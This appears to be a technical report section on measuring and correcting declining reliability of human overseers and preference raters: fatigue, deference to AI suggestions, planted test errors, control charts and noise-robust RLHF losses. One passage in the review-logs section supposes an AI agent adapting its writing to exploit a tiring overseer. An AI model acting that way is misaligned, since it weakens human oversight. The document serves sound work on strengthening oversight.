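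Predictive accuracy alone does not show why an overseer's reliability changed. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* fitted two hidden-state models to rats' choices. One described how evidence builds up to a decision, the other related choices to what the rats had sensed, and they predicted the choices about equally well. Yin and Chen (2016), in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, compared seven models of crowd workers whose pay changed during the work. Random forests, a general-purpose method that combines many decision trees, gave the most consistent predictions without any theory of fatigue or boredom. Such a model is enough for deciding whose next label to trust, but deciding whether to offer a break, hide the AI's suggestions or arrange more practice requires a model of the cause and an observation that the other possible causes would not produce.

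| Cause | Suitable model | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion during a shift | Criterion rises with workload while d′ stays level | Catches and false alarms both fall, and both return after a break |
| Loss of sensitivity from tiredness | d′ falls with workload | Catches fall without a matching fall in false alarms, and recover after rest |
| Lapses of attention | Hidden states | Mistakes come in runs and include obvious cases |
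| Deference | Error table that depends on the AI's answer | Mistakes match the AI's and become rarer when its answer is hidden |
| Habituation | Response weakens with the number of similar prompts | Attention returns when a prompt looks unfamiliar |
| Loss of skill | d′ follows the skill-retention equation | Mistakes remain after rest and without the AI |
| Too much work sent to one person | Curve in items received, with recovery | People with lighter loads do better at the same hour |
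| Learning the task | Practice curve | Early mistakes become rarer and don't return after a break |
| Turnover | Fixed table for each rater, with changing shares of the work | The pool's accuracy changes while each rater's stays the same |
| Unknown or mixed | Wandering accuracy with a filter | None, since the model tracks a change without explaining it |

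## Measuring decline when the right answer is unknown

Most observations that distinguish one cause of decline from another depend on knowing which judgements were mistakes. In everyday work, usually nobody knows, because an organisation that had the right answers wouldn't need an overseer.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Suppose two raters mark answers as faulty or sound, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

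agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Rearranging gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Two raters who are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of items, and 2 × 0.82 − 1 is 0.64, or 0.8 × 0.8. If the raters may differ in accuracy, a single agreement rate can't reveal both numbers, but three raters provide three agreement rates. Writing C₁₂ for 2 × agreement − 1 between raters 1 and 2,

(2p₁ − 1)² = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃.

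Say that rater 1 agrees with rater 2 on 81.5% of items and with rater 3 on 68%, while raters 2 and 3 agree on 64%. The three values of C are 0.63, 0.36 and 0.28, so rater 1 must be 95% accurate. The same calculation gives 85% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3, without a single known answer. (Accuracies of 5%, 15% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method has to assume that raters do better than chance.)

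The formula also requires each overseer to be about as accurate on faulty answers as on sound ones. If 10% of answers are faulty and three overseers approve everything without looking, they always agree. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 100%, although it is 90% and they catch none of the faulty answers.

High agreement is generally weak evidence that raters are reliable when nearly all items belong to one class. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether 568 points in human-written reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. This implies chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement.

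### Shortening the window when raters change

Estimating agreement rates well takes many items, but if raters are changing, the older items are out of date. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the data to choose how far back to look. Its algorithm computes the C values from the most recent item, then from the last 2, 4, 8 and so on. It keeps doubling the window as long as the longer window gives roughly the same values as the shorter one. When the two differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it stops and estimates each rater's accuracy from the shorter window.

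The method assumes that at least three raters label every item, that their mistakes are independent once the true label is given, and that each has an accuracy of at least 50% plus some margin τ. It doesn't assume anything about how fast accuracy changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated accuracies is then at most

(constant / τ²) × the smallest value, over all window lengths r, of [√(ln(nm/δ) / r) + drift over the last r items],

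where n is the number of raters and m the number of window lengths the algorithm may try. The first term shrinks as the window grows, while the second gets larger. The guarantee is that the algorithm does nearly as well as someone who knew the best window in advance.

The bound is too loose to use as a margin of error, though. With the published constants, three raters with a constant accuracy of 90% would have to label over 200 million items before the bound fell below 5 percentage points. The method does much better in practice. Mazzetto and colleagues tested it on software that labelled animal pictures, with a mix of animals that changed every 4,000 images. The combined labels were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% when the weights came from all past data and 60.6% for a simple majority vote. A fixed window of 1,024 items did about as well (62.3%), but a project would have had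 no way of knowing to choose that length.

The paper mentions a tired human labeller as one possible source of drift, but fatigue would probably set in too quickly for this method. With the settings from the paper's experiments, if three raters all dropped suddenly from 90% to 80% accuracy, they would have to label roughly 800 more items before the algorithm discarded the old ones, and by then their work shift might be over. The method is better suited to changes that last for weeks. It also handles only binary labels, and paying three people to label everything is expensive.

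### Raters who copy the same AI

Deference to an AI breaks the assumption that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose three raters are each 90% accurate, and any two of them agree on 82% of items. If each then starts copying an AI that is 80% accurate on a random 80% of items, their true accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 80% = 82%.

When the AI is right, each rater is now right 98% of the time, and two of them agree on 96% of items. When the AI is wrong, each is right only 18% of the time, but two of them still agree on 70% of items, mostly because they have copied the same mistake. Overall agreement rises to 91%.

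| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| Agreement between raters | 82% | 91% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 90% | 95% |

The adaptive window doesn't help because, given enough items, the algorithm would detect the change in agreement and discard the older labels, which were the good ones.

Other kinds of shared error have the same effect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate. If their errors are independent, at least two advisers take each side on 95% of questions, and all 14 are wrong on about 5 questions in 100 million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least two take each side on only 63% of questions, and all 14 are wrong on about 1.5%.

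A project that records the AI's suggestions can at least check for signs of copying. In the example, raters agreed with the AI on 74% of items at first and on 95% later. Independent raters who are 90% accurate would agree with even a perfect AI only 90% of the time, so the raters in the example have either become much more accurate or started copying the AI. The project needs some items with known answers to tell which.

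### Planting errors in real work

Experts can establish the right answers by rechecking a sample of what the overseer approved, but this is very inefficient when errors are rare. If 2% of outputs are faulty, 1,000 approved outputs would contain about two missed errors at a 90% catch rate and about four at 80%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

With seeded test items, a team knows where the errors are because it plants them itself. It takes real outputs that experts have already checked, adds an error to some, leaves the rest unchanged, and mixes both kinds into the normal queue at random. The team has to keep the planted errors out of any training data and make sure that a planted command can't run even if the overseer approves it.

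Other industries already test people with cases whose answers the tester knows. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the US government projects images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results they don't know. They propose a similar test for companies that use AI agents to do AI research, which would measure the share of planted flaws that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Outsiders have tested some of the monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

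How overseers judge sound items matters as much as how they judge faulty ones. Suppose an overseer's catch rate on planted errors rises from 80% to 90%, but their false-alarm rate on sound items rises from 5% to 20%. A test that scored only the planted errors would record an improvement, but the overseer is catching more only because they flag more, and their sensitivity (d′) has fallen from 2.5 to 2.1.

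To detect a fall in the catch rate from p to q with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

planted errors in each of the two periods that it compares.

| Fall in catch rate | Planted errors per period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 60 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |

Detecting a rise in false alarms from 5% to 10% also takes about 430 sound items per period. These numbers are manageable for a large labelling project but not for a small team of specialists. According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week. If one in ten of those were a test, collecting 200 tests would take 40 weeks.

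### Whether planted errors measure the real catch rate

Overseers may learn to recognise planted errors, which can hide a decline in how many real errors they catch. Suppose that at first they recognise none of the planted errors and catch 80% of both planted and real ones. Later they recognise half of the planted errors and always flag those, but they catch only 60% of the other planted errors and of real ones. Their test score is still 80% (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60%). Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

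Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but only 8% of those in another task. The researchers had not seen this gap in their pilot. A team that drew half its planted errors from each task would measure a catch rate of about 42%. If it later drew 70% from the billing task, the rate would rise to about 55%, although nobody had improved. Using new errors in the same proportions each time makes a trend more trustworthy, even if the measured catch rate is too high or too low.

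Tests also make errors more common, and people catch a larger share of common errors than of rare ones. For the ideal overseer described earlier, with a d′ of 2.93, replacing a tenth of the queue with planted errors would raise the error rate from 2% to about 12% and the catch rate from 55% to 78%. A one-week test would therefore overstate the catch rate for the rest of the year. This matters much less if the planting never stops, because the overseer then catches more of the real errors too. That benefit alone may justify permanent testing.

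Good tests help only if someone collects the results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that some airports had not sent complete results of the X-ray tests to the national database, partly because of incompatible software.

### Approvals, comments and review time

Companies already log how people review, and those logs may show signs of decline. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, or that don't grow as the work gets more complex. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less over time, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They propose checking, too, whether the agent's writing gets more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could mean that the agent is adapting to weak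 oversight.

All of these measures can change while an overseer's accuracy stays the same. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, an overseer with a constant 90% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate will approve about 92% of outputs instead of 87%. The fall in comments on GitHub was hard to interpret for the same reason. People may ask fewer questions because the agent now supplies the evidence unprompted. Long unattended runs may also leave no approvals to count. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time.

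Review time may be a weaker sign of reliability than it first appears. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 10.8 minutes include fixing the defect, so some of the extra time was probably a result of catching it.

In other studies, time has been a poor guide to accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators who saw an AI's suggestions deferred to them but worked no faster than annotators who saw none, so timing them would not have revealed the deference.

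The coding study recorded eye movements, heart rate and breathing, but none of them reliably showed who would catch a defect. Counting keystrokes could mislead, because participants spent more of their time not typing on tasks where they caught the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%). They may have been reading or thinking. Asking participants to rate how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Of those who caught one silent defect and missed another, most said they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught. These ratings meant little when researchers compared different people, so an organisation would have to compare each overseer's answers with their own usual ones.

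### Response times and strength of preference

For preference labels, the time a rater takes may contain information that the choice doesn't. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one answer or the other builds up, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. If r is the gap in score between the two answers and a is the height of the threshold, then

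P(rater picks the better answer) = σ(2ar)

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r.

The choice formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reliability (β) of 2a. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. A rater with a high threshold is cautious and waits for more evidence.

| Score gap (r) | Caution (a) | Picks the better answer | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
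| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |

Raters nearly always pick the better answer whether the gap is 2 or 4, so their choices barely distinguish the two, but they decide in half the time when the gap is 4. Response times can therefore make learning more efficient when preferences are strong.

The last row shows a careless rater, who has the same preferences as the rater in the first row but now decides on half as much evidence. To estimate the gap, the model scores choices as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average time, which gives r/a. If a developer assumes that caution is still 1, the estimated gap is 2 instead of 1, so hasty mistakes are treated as evidence of strong preferences.

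The same equations could also be used to detect the problem. If a project regularly shows raters pairs of known difficulty, choices that become quicker but less consistent suggest that *a* has fallen, while choices that become quicker and more consistent suggest clearer preferences. It is too early to rely on this for long answers, because much of the recorded time is spent reading and has to be subtracted first. Sawarni and colleagues also simulated the response times in their experiments, so the results don't show how well the model fits real raters.

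Comparing a rater's preference labels with an expert's is more direct, but it takes many expert labels when the pairs are close. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) gives the expected agreement with the expert as (1 + s × e)/2, where e is the rater's average quality, from 0 to 1, and s is higher for more clear-cut pairs. If e falls from 1 to 0.8, agreement drops from 90% to 82% on clear pairs (s = 0.8) but only from 60% to 58% on close ones (s = 0.2). Detecting the first drop takes about 130 expert labels, and detecting the second takes about 4,700.

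### Control charts and periodic tests

A team that can plant 200 errors every ten weeks could use them all in one test or plant 20 a week. Weekly planting lets the team keep a control chart, a method from factory quality control in which someone plots each new result and investigates any that falls outside a set limit. If overseers normally catch 90% of the planted errors, a sensible limit might be six misses in a week.

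| | Weekly chart | Test every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay if the catch rate drops to 80% | 5 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| Average delay if it drops to 60% | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| False alarms when nothing has changed | one in 88 weeks | one in 400 weeks |

The chart reveals a collapse much sooner than the full test does, and a modest decline somewhat sooner. It also raises more false alarms, and one week's result is a poor estimate of how far performance has fallen. At an 80% catch rate, the standard error is 9 percentage points for one week's result and 3 for the full test. A team can also check for lost skill by periodically testing people without the AI. But people usually know when they are being tested, so the results reflect their ability more than their everyday performance.

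Behavioural signals can also be charted, as long as an alarm leads to a test. If a reviewer's review time suddenly halves, it makes sense to plant more errors that week to see whether the reviewer catches them. The drop alone doesn't justify discipline, because the reviewer may just have been given easier work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that collecting this data is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse it to judge performance. That would also make the data less reliable, because a reviewer who knows that the company rewards long reviews can leave the page open without reading it.

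A less intrusive approach is to measure the overseer's workload. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes estimating how overloaded a submarine's cybersecurity operator is from data the vessel already records. More than 15 nearby contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as high load. An office could use the length of the queue or the number of agents running. Conklin and colleagues describe the link between such data and worse reviewing as a hypothesis they have yet to test. Even if it holds, the data would show only when mistakes are likely, not whether anyone is making them.

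Pooling the test results protects people better. If 50 overseers each see four planted errors, the 200 results can reveal a decline across the team, but each person's four results reveal very little about that person. The employer then can't tell who needs a break or more training, so it has to offer both to everyone.

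## What learning retains when mistakes are random

A tired or distracted rater may press the wrong button for reasons that have nothing to do with the two answers. Mistakes like this do the least harm because they don't favour any kind of answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters' stress, though without data. If the effects of stress are independent and centred on a stable preference, they act like extra noise and averaging weakens them, but a lasting shift in one direction survives averaging. When raters defer to the AI, their mistakes follow the AI's, so they are not random in this sense.

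### Why the order survives

Let p be the probability that a careful overseer prefers answer A to answer B. Suppose that a rater's flip rate at time t, η_t, doesn't depend on what the answers contain. The rater then picks A either by keeping a choice of A or by reversing a choice of B:

observed preference for A = (1 − η_t)p + η_t(1 − p) = η_t + (1 − 2η_t)p.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

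observed preference − ½ = (1 − 2η_t)(p − ½).

Random flips pull every preference towards 50:50 by the same factor. If careful overseers choose A 88% of the time, raters with a flip rate of 10% choose it 80% of the time, and raters with a flip rate of 40% choose it 58% of the time. A stays ahead as long as the flip rate is below one half.

If when a pair is rated is unrelated to its content, so that tired raters see the same mix of pairs as fresh ones, the average flip rate over the whole project can replace η_t. The majority on each pair then still favours the better answer if the average is below one half, even if some raters' flip rates were above one half for a while. The average also determines the theoretical limit on errors in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025), where the error rate approaches one half as the flip rate does.

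Inattention alone can't push the flip rate above one half. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) represents fatigued or inattentive raters by replacing some of their labels with random ones. With two options, a random label is wrong half the time, so a rater who lapses on 40% of pairs has a flip rate of 20%. The rate is the same for a rater who clicks the left-hand answer during every lapse, if the software places the answers at random. A flip rate above one half requires something like mixing up the buttons.

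### What a label is worth

Random flips preserve the order but make it harder to detect. When a choice is nearly even, a small change in p shifts the observed preference by only 1 − 2η times as much, while each label's variance stays about the same. The information in a label depends on the square of that shift divided by the variance, so a noisy label carries (1 − 2η)² of the information in a perfect one.

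| Flip rate | Information per label | Labels needed to match 1,000 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 1,560 |
| 20% | 36% | 2,780 |
| 30% | 16% | 6,250 |
| 40% | 4% | 25,000 |
| 45% | 1% | 100,000 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for training a language model directly on preference labels. To match the guarantee of ordinary training on clean labels, their method needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. The guarantee assumes a simplified model, a known flip rate η, and training answers that cover the relevant features well.

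The loss is even greater on clear-cut pairs. If q is the observed preference, the general formula for the share of information that remains is

(1 − 2η)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

At a flip rate of 10%, a comparison retains 64% of its information about the score gap when the choice is even, 43% when the gap is 2 and 11% when the gap is 4. Careful overseers hardly ever pick the worse answer when the gap is 4, so how rarely they do it indicates how large the gap is. Random flips add many more accidental picks of the worse answer, which obscure how rare the original ones were.

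Now suppose a project collects 10,000 labels on close pairs while its raters' accuracy falls evenly from 90% to 60%. The factor 1 − 2η falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the average of its square is

(0.8³ − 0.2³) / (3 × 0.6) = 0.28.

The labels are therefore worth about 2,800 perfect ones, but only if the project knows how accuracy fell and weights each label in proportion to 1 − 2η, which gives the first labels four times the weight of the last. If the project pools the labels without weights, they are worth about 2,500, because their value then depends on the square of the average factor, 0.5² = 0.25. If accuracy had stayed at 90%, they would have been worth 6,400.

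Keeping raters accurate would therefore help far more than weighting their labels afterwards. Without weights, the last ninth of the labels makes the estimate slightly worse because it adds more noise than information. Dropping it would raise the total from 2,500 to about 2,530.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests weighting each annotator's labels by how consistent that person is. These fixed weights would recover nothing in this example if all the raters became less reliable together.

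### Why the sizes don't survive

A reward model has to learn which answer is better and by how much. If the developer ignores the flips and has unlimited data on a pair, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that pair a score gap of ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the share of labels that favor the better answer. This gap is smaller than the true one.

| True score gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, 25% flips | Fitted gap, 40% flips |
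|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Extremely large | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.41 |

More labels don't help, because the fit converges to these wrong values. If all gaps shrank by the same factor, the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. But large gaps shrink more than small ones, and no fitted gap can exceed ln((1 − η)/η). (A lower reliability parameter, β, does shrink every gap equally. The difference is that a rater with a low β still gets the obvious pairs right, while random flips spoil obvious and close pairs alike.)

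Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proved that if a reward model ranks all answers correctly, training on it yields better answers on average than the starting model gave, even if the scores are otherwise inaccurate. However, the proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately. In a real language model, a change in style affects many answers at once, so the sizes of the differences between scores also matter.

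For example, suppose a more confident style improves nine answers in ten by 1 point and makes the tenth worse by 12, perhaps because it states a dangerous guess as fact. The true average change is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the model shouldn't adopt the style. If 10% of the preference labels are flipped at random, the reward model learns gains of 0.78 and a loss of 2.20, for an average change of 0.70 − 0.22 = +0.48. Training would therefore encourage the style, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

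Numerical ratings can also slow learning when they preserve the order of the true scores but distort their size. In an example from *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023), raters on average report the square of the true score, which squeezes low scores together. In the worst case, halving the loss from choosing worse actions then takes 16 times as much data, instead of the usual four times.

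### When the order changes too

Even when the majority is right on every pair compared, the fitted scores can put two answers in the wrong order, because a reward model gives each answer only one score and the shrunken gaps don't sum the way the true gaps do. Suppose four answers have true scores of 4 (A), 3.5 (B), 2 (C) and 0 (D). Raters with a flip rate of 10% compare A with D, B with C, and C with D, but never A with B.

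The fit puts A 2.05 above D, C 1.42 above D, and B 1.12 above C, so B is 2.54 above D. The reward model therefore ranks B above A by 0.49, although A is truly better by 0.5. This happens because the long gap between A and D shrank more than the two shorter gaps that connect B to D. Enough direct comparisons of A with B would restore the right order.

Most reward models also have to apply what they learn from some answers to others, for instance by scoring an answer as a weighted sum of its features. Whether random flips change the order of the answers then depends on the data. If the features are spread symmetrically in every direction, random flips shrink the weights but keep their proportions, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, so the order stays the same.

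Without such symmetry, random flips can make standard training no better than guessing. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) restates a 2010 result by Long and Servedio that this can happen however rare the flips are, even on examples that a weighted sum could sort perfectly. The result covers the logistic loss, which the Bradley–Terry fit uses. A flipped label that contradicts a large gap incurs a heavy penalty, and the fit may reduce those penalties by misjudging pairs with small gaps. A model flexible enough to match the observed preference on every pair avoids the problem, but needs more data.

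A model can learn the wrong order even without random flips. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers and unlimited clean data. The model has one adjustable number and can raise the second-best answer only by lowering the best. If most comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, training raises the second-best, and the model ends up ranking it above the best. In a model this simple, random flips would weaken the effect but not reverse it, because they multiply all the evidence by the same factor, 1 − 2η.

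### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know the flip rate, they can undo the shrinkage. Let L be the usual training loss for a label, which is −ln σ(fitted gap in favour of the chosen answer), and let L′ be the loss if the rater had chosen the other answer. With an assumed flip rate of ε, Chowdhury and colleagues use

corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

Suppose the model scores the better answer 2 points higher, so that L is 0.127 for a correct label and 2.127 for a flipped one. With ε = 0.1, the corrected losses are −0.123 and 2.377. If 10% of labels really are flipped, the average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, which is the loss from a clean label.

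The price is a noisier loss. The two corrected values differ by the fitted gap divided by 1 − 2ε, so when ε is the true flip rate the variance is

ε(1 − ε) × gap² / (1 − 2ε)².

For a gap of 2, the variance is 0.56 at a flip rate ε of 10%, 24 at 40% and about 2,500 at 49%. It grows without limit as the rate approaches 50%. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the variance as bounded, but they mean a version of the loss that isn't divided by 1 − 2ε. Omitting the division shrinks the signal and the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make learning easier.

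The correction also depends on using the right rate. If the true rate is η and the developer assumes ε, training behaves as if

(η − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

of the labels were still flipped. Suppose a developer measures a rater's flip rate at 10% in the morning and applies it to afternoon labels with a rate of 40%. The remaining flip rate is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, so the correction achieves almost nothing. A true gap of 2 comes out as 0.39, compared with 0.31 without any correction.

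The opposite mistake, applying the afternoon rate to morning labels, is worse because it gives a remaining rate of −150%. On any pair where careful overseers favour one answer more than 62.5% of the time, the loss then keeps falling as the fitted gap grows, so the gap increases until something else stops it. Luo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in simulations with no flipped labels. Ordinary training had a relative error of 0.16, compared with 0.45 for the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, which assumed that some labels were flipped.

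A project can avoid this bias without knowing the whole curve by using the average rate for every label. The remaining flip rate is a linear function of η, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel. In the example of 10,000 labels, a single rate of 25% would be enough. This works only if tired and fresh raters judge the same mix of pairs.

### How well corrections work in practice

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small language model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. The model's reviews scored 0.88 on average with ordinary training and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched the score from training on clean labels. This was a favourable test, because the researchers knew the flip rate and had removed closely matched pairs of reviews.

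Later tests on general requests are less encouraging. Luo and colleagues flipped some of the labels in about 20,000 comparisons and trained a language model on them. Another AI model then judged its answers against those of a model trained on clean labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were judged equally good.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Corrected with the true rate | Luo and colleagues' method |
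|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

The correction recovered only part of the loss. In a similar test by Nishimori and colleagues, it made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the correction is right only on average over many labels, whereas a large model can memorise individual flipped labels.

Luo and colleagues' method estimates a reliability for each label and gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. It can't find most of the flipped labels, because a flipped label on a close pair looks like an ordinary close call. If flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true scores will misclassify 27% of labels when the two scores differ by 1, and 12% when they differ by 2. In the language-model test, the method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels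 and 11–13% of the correct ones.

It isn't clear that the method worked because it found flipped labels, since it also beat ordinary training when no labels were flipped (52.8%). A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well overall, although it corrected flipped and unflipped labels to the same extent. Both methods may instead work by keeping the model from fitting doubtful labels too closely. *PORT* (2026) aims to make finer corrections within answers, on the grounds that discarding a whole pair is wasteful when only some of its words are at fault.

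Nishimori and colleagues avoid having to know the flip rate. They use loss functions in which the loss for a label and the loss for its reverse always add up to the same constant, K. With random flips, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L + ηL′ = (1 − 2η)L + ηK.

The flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same scores remain best. This also holds when η varies over time, as long as the timing is unrelated to the content. In a test where the "better" of two handwritten digits was the larger one, ordinary training fell to 58% accuracy with 40% of the labels flipped, while the best of these losses reached 71%. But these losses recover only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them.

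A loss with this property can still perform poorly. The simplest example, which van Rooyen and colleagues call the "unhinged" loss, is immune to random flips with any kind of model. But *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) showed that it can do no better than guessing, even on simple data with no flips.

### When the newest model gets the most tired raters

All these results require that the time when an answer is rated be unrelated to its content, and the usual way of training language models breaks that condition. A trained model may produce answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a remedy repeated rounds of data collection, in which raters judge the new model's answers and training continues. Raters can't judge a model's answers before the model exists, so if they get worse from round to round, the newest answers always get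 the least reliable labels.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) illustrates how overseers might become less reliable over time. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. By the sixth and seventh batches, they gave the same label several times in a row more often than at the start, and long runs became more common from the fifth batch on. Agreement between annotators fell most steeply in those same batches. If each batch had come from a newer model, the developers would have had the worst labels for the newest models, which they most needed to understand.

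Suppose an early model is sometimes rude, which lowers an answer's score by 2 points, and raters with a flip rate of 10% judge its answers. A later model is polite but sometimes invents sources, which lowers the score by 3 points, and by then the flip rate is 40%. A reward model that ignores the flips learns a penalty of 1.42 for rudeness and 0.37 for invented sources, so it would score a polite answer with an invented source above a rude but honest one. Careful overseers would choose the honest one. This happens even though the average flip rate is only 25% and no rater favoured invented sources.

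Correcting every label with the average error rate would make this worse. The penalty for invented sources would rise only to 0.76, while the penalty for rudeness would grow without limit. Correcting each round with its own error rate would recover the true values of 2 and 3.

The same problem can make progress look slower than it is. If each new model beats the previous one by 1 point, careful overseers would prefer it 73% of the time in every round. With flip rates of 10%, 25% and 40% in successive rounds, the measured rates would be 68%, 62% and 55%. Developers might conclude that training had nearly stopped helping.

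If raters tire only within a shift, shuffling the answers of old and new models solves most of the problem, because each model gets a similar mix of fresh and tired raters. Shuffling can't fix a decline over months, but repeating some old pairs in each new round (as "linking items") can reveal it. If 80% of raters chose one answer in the first round and 58% choose it now, the lead over 50% has shrunk from 30 points to 8, so 1 − 2η is about a quarter of what it was. This comparison works even if no one knows the right answer, but it assumes that people's preferences haven't changed.

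## What learning retains when mistakes are biased or drift

Suppose raters compare two answers while an AI tool recommends one of them. On their own, careful raters would prefer the better answer 80% of the time. If the tool recommends the worse answer, and raters adopt that recommendation at the deference rate δ, then

share choosing the better answer = (1 − δ) × 80%.

Once δ exceeds 37.5%, this share drops below one half and the majority label is wrong. With random flips at the same rate, the better answer would still get 57.5% of the labels. If careful raters prefer the better answer with probability p, the majority label becomes wrong once δ exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 17% when p is 60% and 44% when p is 90%, so as δ grows, the majority label becomes wrong first on the pairs where careful raters are most evenly split.

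More data then makes things worse. At δ = 50%, only 40% of labels favour the better answer, so a majority vote is right 25% of the time with 11 labels and 2% of the time with 101. A reward model fitted to these labels would converge to a score gap of −0.41 instead of the true 1.39, and each new label would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

An overall average would hide the problem. If the tool is right on 90% of pairs, deferring half the time raises the share of labels that favour the better answer from 80% to 85%. The wrong majorities all fall on the other 10% of pairs, so the reward model learns the tool's mistakes. (This happens only if the tool gives every rater the same bad advice about a pair. If it erred at random for each rater, 85% of the labels on every pair would favour the better answer.)

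A developer can't rely on the reward model's own scores for warning either. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), half of the preferences were corrupt. Choosing answers by their reward-model score did no better than choosing at random, even though the scores kept rising.

### A cap on corrupted labels

Some theorems don't require mistakes to be random. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of it in any way. A guarantee against such an attacker also covers tired or deferring raters, as long as they corrupt no more than that fraction.

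The method fits scores to the labels, sets aside the fraction ε that fit worst, refits the scores to the rest, and repeats until the fit barely improves. It then trains a model cautiously on the final scores. The guarantee limits how far the trained model's average true score can fall below the best achievable. The limit's tightness depends on coverage, which is how thoroughly the comparisons explore the features on which answers can differ.

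| What the comparisons cover | Loss grows roughly as | To halve the limit, cut ε to |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | ε | a half |
| The features that matter to the best policy | ε^(1/4) | a sixteenth |
| The same, with an extra condition on coverage | √ε | a quarter |

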